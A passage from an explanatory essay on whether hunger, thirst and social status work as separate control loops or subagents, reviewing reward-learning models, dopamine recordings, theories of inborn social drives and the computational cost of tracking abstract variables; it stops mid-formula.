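If the drive weights never change, the model gives the same values as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the expected total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected totals. Separate value functions therefore make a difference only in animals whose needs vary. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight for a need could be proportional to the set point minus the current level. The weight would then be a control error that determines how much salt matters to the animal, while the animal would learn where to find salt from reward prediction errors.

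The basic model learns about salt equally well regardless of the animal's state, but real animals seem to learn more about what they currently need. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they first encountered when sated. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by its drive weight, so the estimate changes by αmᵢ²δᵢ. An animal exactly at its set point for salt has a weight of 0, so it would learn nothing about where salt is. In this version, Robinson and Berridge's rats could learn about the salt lever only because they disliked salt.

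### Other ways to explain the salt lever

The rats may have planned with a world model, remembering that the lever brings salt and working out that salt would now be good. Their behaviour therefore does not prove that they had a separate value function for salt. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may plan this way in such tasks, but they argue for a simpler mechanism because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily state.

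Another alternative is the successor representation, which stores how often each situation tends to lead to every other one. Combining this with the current worth of each situation gives new values immediately. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it performed about as well as the Reward Bases model, but it had to store 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for three separate value functions. However, it can adapt to any change in what is rewarding, while the Reward Bases model can adapt only to changes in the weights of needs it already tracks.

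A learner could also treat "salt lever while short of salt" and "salt lever while not short of salt" as different situations. It would probably fail the test, since it would have no experience of the first. According to Millidge and colleagues, Keramati and Gutkin's basic learner, which has a single overall value function, would also need to taste the salt again.

### Do dopamine neurons differ by need?

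Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are the best-known candidates for carrying reward prediction errors. On the standard account, they all carry roughly the same error signal. If the brain learns about each need separately, some of these neurons should respond more to food and others more to water.

Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that had recorded single dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for different types of reward. In it, Lak and colleagues showed a monkey five pictures that stood for three volumes of juice and two amounts of banana. The monkey's earlier choices had shown how much it valued each reward, and its two favourites were the largest amounts of juice and banana. If the brain used a single error signal, that signal should have risen for both, and neurons that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other.

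When Millidge and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, they found a correlation close to zero. When they mixed up the juice and banana trials at random 1,000 times, the correlation was higher every time. Two neurons fired less than their resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the larger amount of banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to value depended significantly on the type of reward, while chance alone would produce about one at the threshold they used.

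Most of the 19 neurons responded to a mixture of food and fluid, and all of them responded more to rewards that the monkey valued more. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network in which each dopamine neuron carried a random mixture of errors, and the network still learned the correct values for juice and banana. So the brain could learn about each need separately without dedicating a set of dopamine neurons to it.

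The recordings come from nineteen neurons in one monkey, which Millidge and colleagues acknowledge is a small basis for a theory. The experiment also can't separate hunger from thirst very well, because juice contains sugar and banana contains water. The monkey wanted both rewards throughout, so the recordings don't test whether drive weights change the response.

Evidence about the weights comes from a different experiment, in which rats had eaten their fill of one of two rewards, food or sucrose. The rats released less dopamine when the lever for that reward appeared than when the other lever did, even on the first trial, before they had received the unwanted reward from the lever again. The Reward Bases model reproduces this pattern, but Millidge and colleagues fitted two weights to eight measurements to achieve this. The experiment measured total dopamine, which can't show whether different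 neurons responded to different needs.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found a much clearer separation between responses to food and water. They recorded individual dopamine neurons in mice while infusing water or liquid food straight into the stomach, bypassing taste. In the 20 minutes after the infusions, 49% of the neurons became more active only after water, 3% only after food and 1% after both. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food.

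Grove and colleagues also activated the hunger and thirst neurons directly. This alone had little or no effect on the dopamine neurons, but activating thirst neurons increased the dopamine neurons' later response to water, and activating hunger neurons changed their response to nutrients much as food deprivation does. A drive weight should behave roughly this way, changing the size of the signal when the relevant substance arrives but producing no signal by itself.

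These signals also matter for learning. Mice quickly came to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, unless the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. But a signal that rises when the body absorbs water is a reward prediction error only if it shrinks when the animal fully expects the water. The stomach-infusion experiments therefore support separate teaching signals for food and water more directly than they support separate value functions.

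### A common currency of value

A good argument against the brain keeping needs separate at every stage is that an animal choosing between juice and banana must compare them. The simplest way is to put both on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. They have often looked for it in the prefrontal cortex, but dopamine neurons, which send fibres to the frontal cortex, also provide some evidence for it.

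*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) reviews evidence that monkeys' dopamine responses increase with the size and probability of a reward, and decrease if the monkey has to wait for it or if it tastes bitter. When monkeys prefer one type of reward to another, the dopamine response to the preferred type is larger.

In one experiment, monkeys chose between safe and risky amounts of juice, and their choices implied a utility function that is steepest for middling amounts. The responses of dopamine neurons to unexpected juice followed nearly the same curve. In another experiment, a monkey came to prefer a picture followed by juice and artificial stimulation of its dopamine neurons over one followed by juice alone. Extra dopamine activity therefore seems to make an option more valuable in general.

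The utility experiment used only juice, so it can't show that different needs share the scale. Evidence from different types of reward is more relevant, and some of it comes from the study by Lak and colleagues that Millidge and colleagues reanalysed. Both readings of that study can be right, because a neuron can respond more to whatever the monkey values more while its response also rises more steeply with the value of juice than with the value of banana.

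A common currency for choice is also compatible with separate learning. In the Reward Bases model, the common currency is the sum V(x), but the animal stores the separate forecasts that make up the sum. Evidence that animals compare food and water on one scale therefore counts against subsystems that stay separate until the animal acts, but not against separate forecasts that the brain adds up when it has to choose.

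Differences among dopamine neurons also don't settle whether the animal stores one value function or several. Millidge and colleagues compare their model with one based on feature-specific prediction errors, in which each dopamine neuron receives information about only some features of a situation, such as where the animal is or what it sees. The neurons respond differently, but as a population they still carry one reward prediction error, which trains one value function. The seven selective neurons in the monkey are compatible with either model.

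A better test would be to silence mainly the dopamine neurons that respond to food while animals that are both hungry and thirsty learn where to find food and water. If the brain has separate value functions, the animals should have trouble learning where food is but learn normally about water. If it has only one, they should have trouble learning about both. The test would be hard to do if most dopamine neurons respond to both food and water.

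### Separate errors without agents

The evidence for separate control errors is strong, because experimenters can turn off thirst without disrupting eating. The evidence for separate teaching signals is reasonably good in mice but weak in monkeys. The main support for separate value functions is still that they explain behaviour well, but planning could also explain that behaviour.

Even if all three exist, hunger and thirst need not be subagents. A mouse with active hunger neurons will search for food and work to get it, but the neurons themselves need not contain a plan. In the Reward Bases model, the value function for salt is a list of expected amounts, one for each situation. It improves with experience, but it doesn't select actions, because behaviour depends on the sum of the values for all needs. When the salt-deprived rat approaches a lever it used to avoid, the whole rat is adapting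 its behaviour to a new need, but only one multiplier inside it has to change.

A simple rule that food will soon make the blood more concentrated would be enough to explain why thirst neurons respond to eating. So although one need becomes more pressing as the animal satisfies another, this does not by itself show that hunger and thirst are competing agents. Evidence of agency would have to show more, such as a hunger subsystem that changes its strategy when thirst repeatedly overrides it.

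## Could a subsystem track something as abstract as social status?

The thirst neurons sit in roughly the same place in every mouse, so genes can connect them to drinking before the animal has learned anything. Status has no comparable set of neurons. A child has to learn what a head teacher is, what counts as showing off, and why it matters who laughed at whose joke. Her brain stores these concepts in connections that form during her life, and her brother's brain will store them differently. Genes that gave her a desire for status would have to connect a motive to a concept that did not exist when her brain first formed.

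### Can genes reach a learned concept?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't look up how many trees the system believes there are, because it has no world model yet and nobody can say which circuits will come to represent trees. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify a circuit that fires exactly when a person thinks about death. He includes the thought that someone else has higher status among the other things that no inborn circuit can detect.

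Genes can make use of anything in a predictable location, such as the cells that carry signals out of the eye. A simple inborn circuit could therefore detect cute faces and trigger a reward. Turner concludes that evolution shaped human values mainly through simple circuits like this one and the general settings of the brain's learning systems.

Perhaps learned concepts also end up in predictable places. Circuits that detect edges form in the same visual area in nearly everyone, and the concept of a person might form at a fairly constant distance from them. Turner answers that the brains of people who are blind from birth develop very differently. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. He gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about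 people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%.

The argument works well against a direct connection from genes to concepts, but less well against an indirect one. One commenter brought up imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows large moving things nearby, which are almost always its parents, so it learns to recognise them and eventually follows only them. Early on, a chick can also imprint on a human or a glider. Turner replied that imprinting relies on cues the chick senses directly, so it doesn't show that genes can connect to an abstract concept. He asked what cue could reliably identify something like being cheated.

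Kulveit objected that organisms were regulating their bodies, finding food and avoiding danger long before the cortex evolved. Evolution could therefore connect a new world model to the old regulators through interoception, the brain's sense of the state of the body, without having to search the model for the right concepts. When someone recognises a lion, older circuits release chemicals whose effects she feels in her body. A world model that learns to predict such feelings will connect them to its concept of a lion, so no gene has to specify where that concept is.

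Turner later agreed that the essay should have discussed this older circuitry more, but he asked how anyone knows that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. In the case of status, Kulveit would have to identify which bodily signal marks a rise or fall in rank, but he doesn't do so in his reply.

### From crude detectors to other people's opinions

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into two parts. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, generates inborn rewards through circuits specified by genes. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns everything during life. Its concepts have no meaning in the steering part, yet rewards can depend on them. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute can feel very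 different from hearing that Fang does, although the sentences are nearly the same.

Byrnes starts with a fear of spiders. The steering part contains a crude detector for skittering movement. When it fires, the heart races and attention jumps to the spider. A predictor in the learning part takes the person's current thoughts as input and learns which of them go with this reaction. After some encounters, it responds to the word "spider", a web, or a certain corner of the basement, and can trigger the reaction when no spider is in sight. The genes supply the detector and the predictor's learning rule, and the predictor learns to respond to the concept of a spider through experience.

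The jump in attention affects what the predictor learns. Without it, if a spider appeared while someone was daydreaming about a singer, the predictor might connect the racing heart with the singer.

Admiration takes more steps, because the steering part needs some sign of what another person feels. Suppose Maya meets her boss in a corridor:

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and gait respond, and switch on a signal in the steering part that stands for the presence of another person.
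2. This signal briefly turns Maya's attention away from her own body.
3. Her world model can still represent feelings. With her own body out of attention, it settles on the feelings that fit her boss, who looks pleased.
4. A predictor that learned from Maya's own pleasure responds to this representation as it would if the pleasure were hers.
5. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering part handles the predictor's output as information about the boss, and generates a reward.

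The whole sequence lasts a fraction of a second. Byrnes says that it may be only a learned association between a person and a feeling, so Maya need not imagine being her boss. The account also implies that inborn social reactions depend only on what others seem to feel. If Maya worked out that her boss was looking at a saxophone, the steering part could not use that information.

In simplified form, the reward is

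reward = f × a × p,

where p is how pleased the other person seems, a is how much the encounter seems to matter, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If p is 2 and f is 1, a boss with an a of 3 produces a reward of 6, while a neighbour with an a of 1 produces a reward of 2. If f is −1, another person's pleasure is unpleasant and their misery is rewarding.

The account so far explains compassion and spite. Byrnes explains the desire for admiration by noting that the detectors respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact with Maya, turns to face her or says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about Maya. The reward therefore comes mostly when someone feels good while thinking about her, and she learns to seek that in particular. The predictor then extends the reward to people who are absent or imagined.

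Byrnes thinks this "drive to feel liked / admired" is central to status-seeking. A similar circuit that responded to other people's fear would produce a drive to feel feared. These drives correspond to the two sources of rank that *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) distinguishes: prestige, which comes from competence or from benefiting others, and dominance, which comes from aggression or intimidation.

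Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, but calls the circuits for particular social drives speculative and at best oversimplified. A later version, the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), keeps the division into two parts. In the discussion of his follow-up essay *Social drives 2*, Byrnes guesses that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, much as hunger neurons and neighbouring fullness neurons do. As far as he knows, nobody has identified these groups.

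Most of the evidence is everyday experience. Byrnes's nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes used to think that approval is more rewarding the more we admire the person who gives it. He now thinks the reward depends on how much the encounter seems to matter. The anecdote fits both versions, so this kind of evidence doesn't narrow the theory down much. Researchers could get better evidence by finding the inborn face detector, tracing which neurons it connects to, and checking whether any of them respond to every sign of another animal's presence.

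### Is it status that the brain tracks?

Byrnes's inborn circuit generates a reward when someone who matters seems pleased with Maya. Her world model can learn that promotions and good jokes lead to such moments, and she may then work for years towards a promotion. She would behave like someone with a subsystem for status, although the circuit doesn't estimate status and responds only to how another person seems to feel.

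*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* takes the opposite view, that evolution made the abstract concept itself a goal. The essay contrasts status with male sexual preferences. A man may still find a woman attractive after learning she is infertile, which suggests that his desire is attached to visible signs of fertility. Such signs are hard to list for status, because its markers vary so much between cultures and keep changing. People even want prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

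Byrnes replied that the rewards first arise when people meet in person and then spread to situations with a similar meaning, such as an online conversation. He expects that people will sometimes seek approval that doesn't bring status, for example if they become hooked on flattering digital companions. One test is whether praise from a program that praises everyone loses its appeal once people know how the program works. It should if people want status itself, but the praise could stay pleasant if the reward comes from a predictor trained on signs of approval.

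The essay also raises the concern that we may call something "status" only because people turned out to seek it. A later reviewer of the essay had learned that grooming marks rank in some primates, but this did not make the reviewer want to be groomed. People may therefore be pursuing a particular set of human signs and relationships, which our concept of status was made to fit.

### Status as a means to other rewards

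A simpler explanation needs no inborn social reward. Respected people get help, food, partners and protection, so a learner that starts out caring only about those things will come to value respect. If praise is always followed one step later by a treat worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the learner will come to value praise at 9.

Learned value should fade when the reward stops. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty occasions of praise with no treat would reduce the value of praise from 9 to about 1.1. But people compete for standing in video games and obscure hobbies for years, often with little to gain outside them. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because respect still brings rewards elsewhere and the learner may not distinguish the two kinds of respect very well.

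*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. This could be true whether approval is an inborn reward or became rewarding because it so often came before one.

Differences between people might help show whether the desire for status is inborn or learned. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes treats the drives behind status-seeking as inborn, and much stronger in some people than in others. If people wanted status only because they had learned that it is useful, those who grew up in similar circumstances should mostly have learned to want it. But learning could also produce differences, because circumstances vary even between siblings, and a child who is good at something that others admire gains more from seeking status.

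Even proof that genes affect how much people want status would not show that genes encode the concept of status. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* estimated that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. A gene that made approval slightly more pleasant could make someone more ambitious without specifying anything about careers.

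### Status as a cultural concept

Beren Millidge, one of the developers of the Reward Bases model, put more weight on culture in 2023. He argued that human values are mainly concepts in the world model, which people acquire largely through language. A child hears others call certain people and actions good, and her brain learns to predict such talk. "Success" and "respect" become prominent concepts because people talk about them often. The brain then attaches positive or negative feeling to these concepts, partly from direct praise and blame, and the feeling spreads to related concepts. If a child's family always speaks of surgeons with admiration, she may come to want to be one before any surgeon has rewarded her.

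Millidge thinks culture has the most influence when basic needs are met. A starving person is mostly looking for food, while a comfortable person gets few strong inborn rewards from one moment to the next and can instead do what someone like her is supposed to do. Millidge called the proposal speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

Byrnes objected that impressing one's friends is an inborn reward, like eating when hungry, so a comfortable person doesn't run out of inborn rewards. He also saw no reason to give words a special role, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another. Kulveit likewise thought evolution had to supply drives for things like status, and that these drives remain active in comfortable people. Millidge largely accepted that gains in status are directly rewarding, and explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general. He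 maintained that people pursue status by living up to the values around them, so the same drive can lead to very different behaviour in different cultures.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how much is innate and how much is learned. Culture has to supply the markers of status, because no gene could specify a doctorate or a military medal. But a brain that learned only to predict what people admire could describe a status hierarchy in detail without wanting to rise in it. Something has to make high status attractive, and a learned association can do that only if it starts from something already rewarding.

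Researchers have a similar disagreement about social norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes criticises the theory that humans inherit psychological mechanisms specialised for rules, and defends an alternative based on cultural evolution. Winegard (2020) proposes that humans evolved special mechanisms for assessing each person's value to a coalition, and that they defer to more valuable people. Such mechanisms would face Turner's problem, because value to a coalition is at least as abstract as status.

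### The need for company

Being alone and being at the bottom of a group are different problems. A well-liked junior employee has company but little rank, while a feared dictator may have the reverse. There is considerably better evidence for a control loop that tracks company than for one that tracks rank.

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which 40 adults spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After each, they looked at pictures of food and of people socialising while a scanner recorded their brain activity. A midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more to food after the fast and more to social pictures after the isolation. The response was stronger in people who reported more craving. However, activity in parts of the striatum and cortex differed between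 the two cravings.

A scanner averages the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the shared midbrain response could come from separate groups of cells for food and company. The experiment shows that isolation creates a craving, but it did not test whether a certain amount of company ends it.

Isolated mice seek more contact than usual when they rejoin others. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two directly connected groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One group becomes active during isolation and promotes social seeking, and the other becomes active at reunion and reduces it. This closely resembles hunger, which also has one signal for need and another for having had enough.

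The mice also required touch. Sight, sound and smell were not enough for them to detect company or to satisfy their need for it. A control loop for company can therefore rely on a signal from the skin, which genes can connect to the hypothalamus without any concept of a friend. People can feel lonely on a crowded train, so human loneliness presumably involves more than touch.

### What happens when rank falls

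In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), Anderson, Hildreth and Howland define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. They reviewed earlier studies and found that well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on status, and that people watch for changes in their status and react strongly to threats to it. These patterns held across cultures, ages and personalities. They also concluded that the desire for status does not simply derive from the need to belong. But the desire could be universal because it is inborn or because status is useful everywhere, so we can't infer from their review how the brain produces it.

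Experiments on mice can examine the mechanism more directly. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, used a contest in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. They rigged the contests so that dominant mice lost to their subordinates. These mice fell in rank and began to behave as if depressed, but recovered when they regained their position.

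The rigged defeats produced a negative reward prediction error, but natural defeats did not. This error activated the lateral habenula, a region that responds to disappointing outcomes. The habenula inhibited a part of the prefrontal cortex that supports competitive effort, making retreat more likely.

A reward prediction error is not by itself evidence of a set point for rank. If a mouse that always loses had such a set point, it would have a large and lasting control error but little reward prediction error, because it expects to lose.

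The defeated mice also competed less after they fell in rank. A simple control loop would have made them try harder, unless they had learned that effort was useless or some other process had switched the loop off.

Two theories of self-esteem differ on whether it works like a control loop. According to sociometer theory, associated with the psychologist Mark Leary, self-esteem tracks how far others accept us. When it falls, we try to repair our relationships, so self-esteem works like a control loop. Hierometer theory holds that self-regard tracks status and adjusts how assertive we are. High self-regard encourages a person to compete, while low self-regard encourages her to give way and avoid contests she would probably lose. This tends to preserve differences in rank, whereas a control loop would push everyone back towards a set point.

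*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues, 2016) introduced hierometer theory and compared it with sociometer theory in two large surveys. The results consistently supported hierometer theory and gave mixed support to sociometer theory. But both surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether low status makes people less assertive or being unassertive lowers their status. Self-esteem may also respond to both acceptance and status.

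### Can people have enough status?

A mouse with enough water in its blood stops drinking. If status works the same way, people should stop wanting more of it once they reach a certain level, and start striving again when they fall below that level. A reviewer of the essay on evolution and status thought that people try to have enough status more than they try to maximise it, but gave no evidence.

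People who turn down promotions are weak evidence of a set point for status, because a promotion brings longer hours and harder decisions as well as respect. Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn aversion to leading, and suggests in *Social status part 2/2* that those who avoid it dislike some of its consequences. A speaker who has had enough applause for one evening doesn't settle the matter either, because a set point concerns a longer-lasting level. Similarly, someone can be full after a meal and still be short of energy over the month.

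A better experiment would give people a lasting rise in status, without their having to give anything up, and then measure how hard they work to rise further. If people have a set point for status, their effort should drop to almost nothing once they reach it. They might even try to lower their status if it rose past that point, as an overheated animal tries to cool down. If they simply want more status, they should keep working for it, though perhaps less hard as each gain matters less to them.

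A defender of the set point could say that it moves. Suppose someone rates her own standing from 0 to 100 and always aims for 10 points more than she has. Her error is 10 whether she stands at 40 or 90. She would behave the same way as someone who just wants more, so the claim that she has a set point would add nothing unless a researcher could predict where it will be.

Putting the set point permanently out of reach has a similar effect. Take reward as a fall in drive again, with h as a person's current standing and k as a gain in it. If drive is the plain distance s − h, the reward for the gain is

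(s − h) − (s − h − k) = k.

If drive is simply the distance to the set point, the set point cancels out and every gain is worth its own size. If drive is the square of that distance, the set point matters. With a set point of 100, a gain of 10 is worth 60² − 50² = 1,100 to someone whose status is 40, but only 20² − 10² = 300 to someone whose status is 80. But this is just diminishing returns, which a utility function for status could describe equally well.

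No experiment described here has found a level of rank at which people or mice stop wanting more. Until one does, it is safer to treat rank as a quantity that people try to increase, or at least not lose. Kulveit's description of hunger fits the need for company fairly well, but a subsystem for rank could work with an estimate of rank and a preferred direction, without a set point.

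## What does it cost to track a high-level variable?

Kulveit remarks that tracking social status seems to take a lot of computation, but doesn't estimate how much. We can make a rough estimate by counting the judgements involved. A single number can summarise how hungry an animal is, but status depends on relations between people, and a group of 30 contains 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Status also depends on opinion, and if each member has a view of who ranks higher in every pair, that makes 30 × 435 = 13,050 judgements. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit adds that people probably also simulate how others simulate someone else. Tracking what each member believes about every other member's views would take 30 × 29 × 435 = 378,450 judgements.

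These figures apply to a brain that stores every judgement separately, which people's brains almost certainly don't do. To see how people might manage with less, it helps to consider separately what it takes to infer a variable's present level, to predict how actions would change it, and to plan for it together with other variables.

### Inferring rank from a few encounters

Someone who knows that Ana outranks Ben and that Ben outranks Carla can conclude that Ana outranks Carla without seeing the two together. Psychologists call this transitive inference. If a group of 30 has a strict order, 29 comparisons between neighbours in that order are enough to work out all 435 pairs. Tracking each member's opinion of who outranks whom also takes less memory if the opinions are stored as rankings, because 30 rankings of 30 people contain 900 positions, while storing every pair separately would take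 13,050 judgements.

In *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* (Kumaran, Melo and Duzel, 2012), 26 participants learned to rank seven people in a fictitious company by power and, at the same time, seven galaxies by how much of a precious mineral they contained. In training, participants saw only neighbours in each ranking, guessed which was higher, and learned whether they were right. In the tests, they saw pairs such as the third and the sixth and got no feedback, so they had to work out the remaining 15 pairs in each ranking from the six they had trained on.

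All but one participant became proficient, and they learned about people and galaxies equally well. So the abstract social variable was no harder to learn than the non-social one, as long as someone supplied correct feedback. In brain scans, activity in the posterior hippocampus, part of a region important for memory, tracked participants' growing knowledge of how both the people and the galaxies were ordered. Activity in the amygdala and anterior hippocampus tracked only their knowledge of the people.

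In a later experiment with longer orders, reported in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* (Kumaran, Banino and colleagues, 2016), participants learned the order of power in two nine-person companies, one that included the participant and one that included a close friend. Participants needed about 200 trials to become proficient, even though the feedback was always correct.

The researchers compared several explanations of how participants learned. A learner that credits people for winning fails at this task, because everyone except the top and bottom person beats one neighbour and loses to the other. A learner modelled on chess ratings can succeed, because a win against a strong opponent raises a rating by more than a win against a weak one. But it updates its ratings of only the two people in each trial. A third learner uses Bayesian inference and holds many guesses, each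 covering the power of all nine people, so a single result can change its estimate of someone who wasn't involved.

For the participants' own company, the Bayesian learner, with an allowance for forgetting, fitted 22 of the 28 participants better than the chess-style learner did. For the friend's company, it fitted 23 of the 28 better. Its advantage came almost entirely from the first half of the experiment, when participants were most uncertain. People may therefore do more computation after each encounter so that they need fewer encounters, which makes sense if contests are rare or dangerous.

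The brain also seems to retrieve rank when the task doesn't require it. When participants sorted the same faces by company, activity in the left amygdala and anterior hippocampus still varied with each person's rank. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked changes in what participants knew about their own company but not about their friend's, even when neither person appeared in the trial. Tracking a hierarchy that includes oneself may therefore require processing that tracking a neutral ranking does not.

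Outside the laboratory, evidence about rank is usually less clear. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* notes that in natural conditions people often infer rank from behaviour and demeanour, and learn hierarchies gradually. But people also publish rankings, which spare others from working out the order from pairwise comparisons. *Face the Hierarchy* gives universities, sports and the world's billionaires as examples.

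A ranking saves effort only if the group has a consistent order. Suppose Ana defers to Ben about money, Ben defers to Carla about music, and Carla defers to Ana about food. No single ranking fits all three facts. A brain could keep a separate ranking for each subject, which takes more effort, or keep one ranking and sometimes be wrong.

### Predicting what an action will do

A slice of bread supplies about the same energy whoever is watching, but a joke mocking Maya's boss could raise or lower her status, depending on who hears it and how they react. If each of six listeners might laugh, stay silent or take offence, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of reactions. Six separate predictions would be enough if the listeners reacted independently, but people often glance at each other before deciding whether to laugh.

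Kulveit mentions that people can save effort by simulating each other on the same mental hardware and adding only the individual differences. Maya can ask how she would take the joke and then correct for what she knows about her boss, so she doesn't need a complete model of the boss. But Kumaran and colleagues point out that their participants could not have worked out who had power in a friend's company by using themselves as a template. Simulation can help Maya predict how people will react, but she still has to learn who has power.

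An employee would have less to predict if her brain pursued a simpler variable than her status in the group. On Steven Byrnes's account, the inborn reward depends on how pleased someone who matters seems to be, so she could concentrate on predicting that person's reaction and ignore most of the group. But this could make her behave differently than if she tracked status. For example, she might flatter her boss to please him, even if that lowered her standing among her colleagues.

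### Planning for several variables together

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted a model simple enough to explain how people choose their steps while walking. They compared the computation needed to plan for everything jointly with the computation needed to divide the task into modules, each with its own goal and set of states.

Value iteration, a common planning method, repeatedly sweeps through all the states and improves its estimate of how good each one is. For every state and action, it goes through every state that might come next, so one sweep over S states and A actions takes on the order of S² × A operations.

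Suppose a person tracks food, company and rank, and each can be at 10 levels. A joint planner has to consider every combination, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 states and 1,000² = 1,000,000 operations per action. Three separate planners need 10² = 100 operations each, or 300 in total. Each further variable multiplies the cost of joint planning by 100 but adds only 100 operations to separate planning:

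| Variables | Joint states | Joint planning, operations per action | Separate planning, operations per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

Planning for each variable separately saves computation only if the modules hardly interact, meaning that an action's effect on one variable doesn't depend on the levels of the others. This is nearly true of avoiding a kerb and heading for a shop. It is less true of eating and drinking, since food makes an animal thirsty. Rank probably interacts with almost everything. Taking the last portion at dinner relieves a person's hunger, but how much respect they lose depends on who is at the table and how those people already regard them. Separate planning may therefore be least accurate for abstract variables, where joint planning is also least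 feasible.

Separate planners also share one body. If food is to the north and water to the south, the food planner might plan ten steps north while the water planner plans ten steps south. Each plan may be good by itself, but the animal can't carry out both at once.

Zhang and colleagues save further effort by not storing values in advance. If a module's goal is to reach an object worth r, and the object will be d steps away after an action, they value the action at r × γᵈ, where γ is the module's discount factor. With γ at 0.9, an object worth 10 that is three steps away contributes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The same formula works for every similar object, including those in rooms the person has never seen. The formula requires knowing the distance, which a walker can see, but Maya has no comparable way to see how many steps she is from a promotion.

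### One learner for each need

Modules could also make learning easier. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a single learner with a team of four learners, one for each need. The simulated agent moved around a grid where four resources clustered in different places. It could see the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level had a set point of 5, started at 0.5, fell slightly at every step, and rose when the agent reached the matching resource. An agent that stayed beside one resource would satisfy one need while the other three levels ran down.

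The single learner received one reward for reducing its overall drive, computed with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. In the modular agent, each learner received a reward for only one need and estimated how good each of the four possible moves was for that need. The agent added the four estimates for each move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular agent's advantage did not come from being larger.

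Reinforcement learners usually need to try random moves at the start, or they may settle on a poor strategy. The single learner improved as the researchers lengthened this random phase. The modular agent needed almost no random phase to do at least as well as the best single learners. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner at first overshot its set points.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also serves as exploration for the others. When the agent uses what it already knows to get water, the food learner sees parts of the grid it would not have chosen to visit, and may discover food there.

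In a second test, halfway through the agent's life, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agent had never experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. But the agents also had different reward formulas, which may explain part of this result. With the exponents used here (n = 4, m = 2), removing a deficit of 2 when all other needs are satisfied earns a reward of √(2⁴) = 4 under either formula. Once one level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its set point, the same improvement earns the single learner only √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴), or about 0.04, while the modular agent still earns 4. A fairer test of modularity would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards.

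*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same group, compared the two designs in various environments. Modular agents again explored without an added incentive, adapted well when the environment changed, and kept regulating themselves well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages to this built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

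These needs were physiological variables, and the agent in the 2022 simulation could read their levels directly. Each level changed only through its own resource and a constant rate of loss. The results support separate learning for needs like food and water, but they don't show that a separate learner for status would be practical. The simulation also didn't test the saving that Zhang and colleagues calculated, because each of the four learners received the full view and all four internal levels instead of a smaller problem.

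### How much detail is worth having?

Kulveit treats limited resources for thinking as an important part of his model, and suggests that the brain has been under heavy pressure to be efficient because it uses so much energy. A model that keeps every detail takes too many resources, but one that leaves out too much is useless. The study of bounded rationality asks how well an agent can do when thinking uses up limited resources.

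Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turn this into a formula. They define the value of a simplified representation c as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

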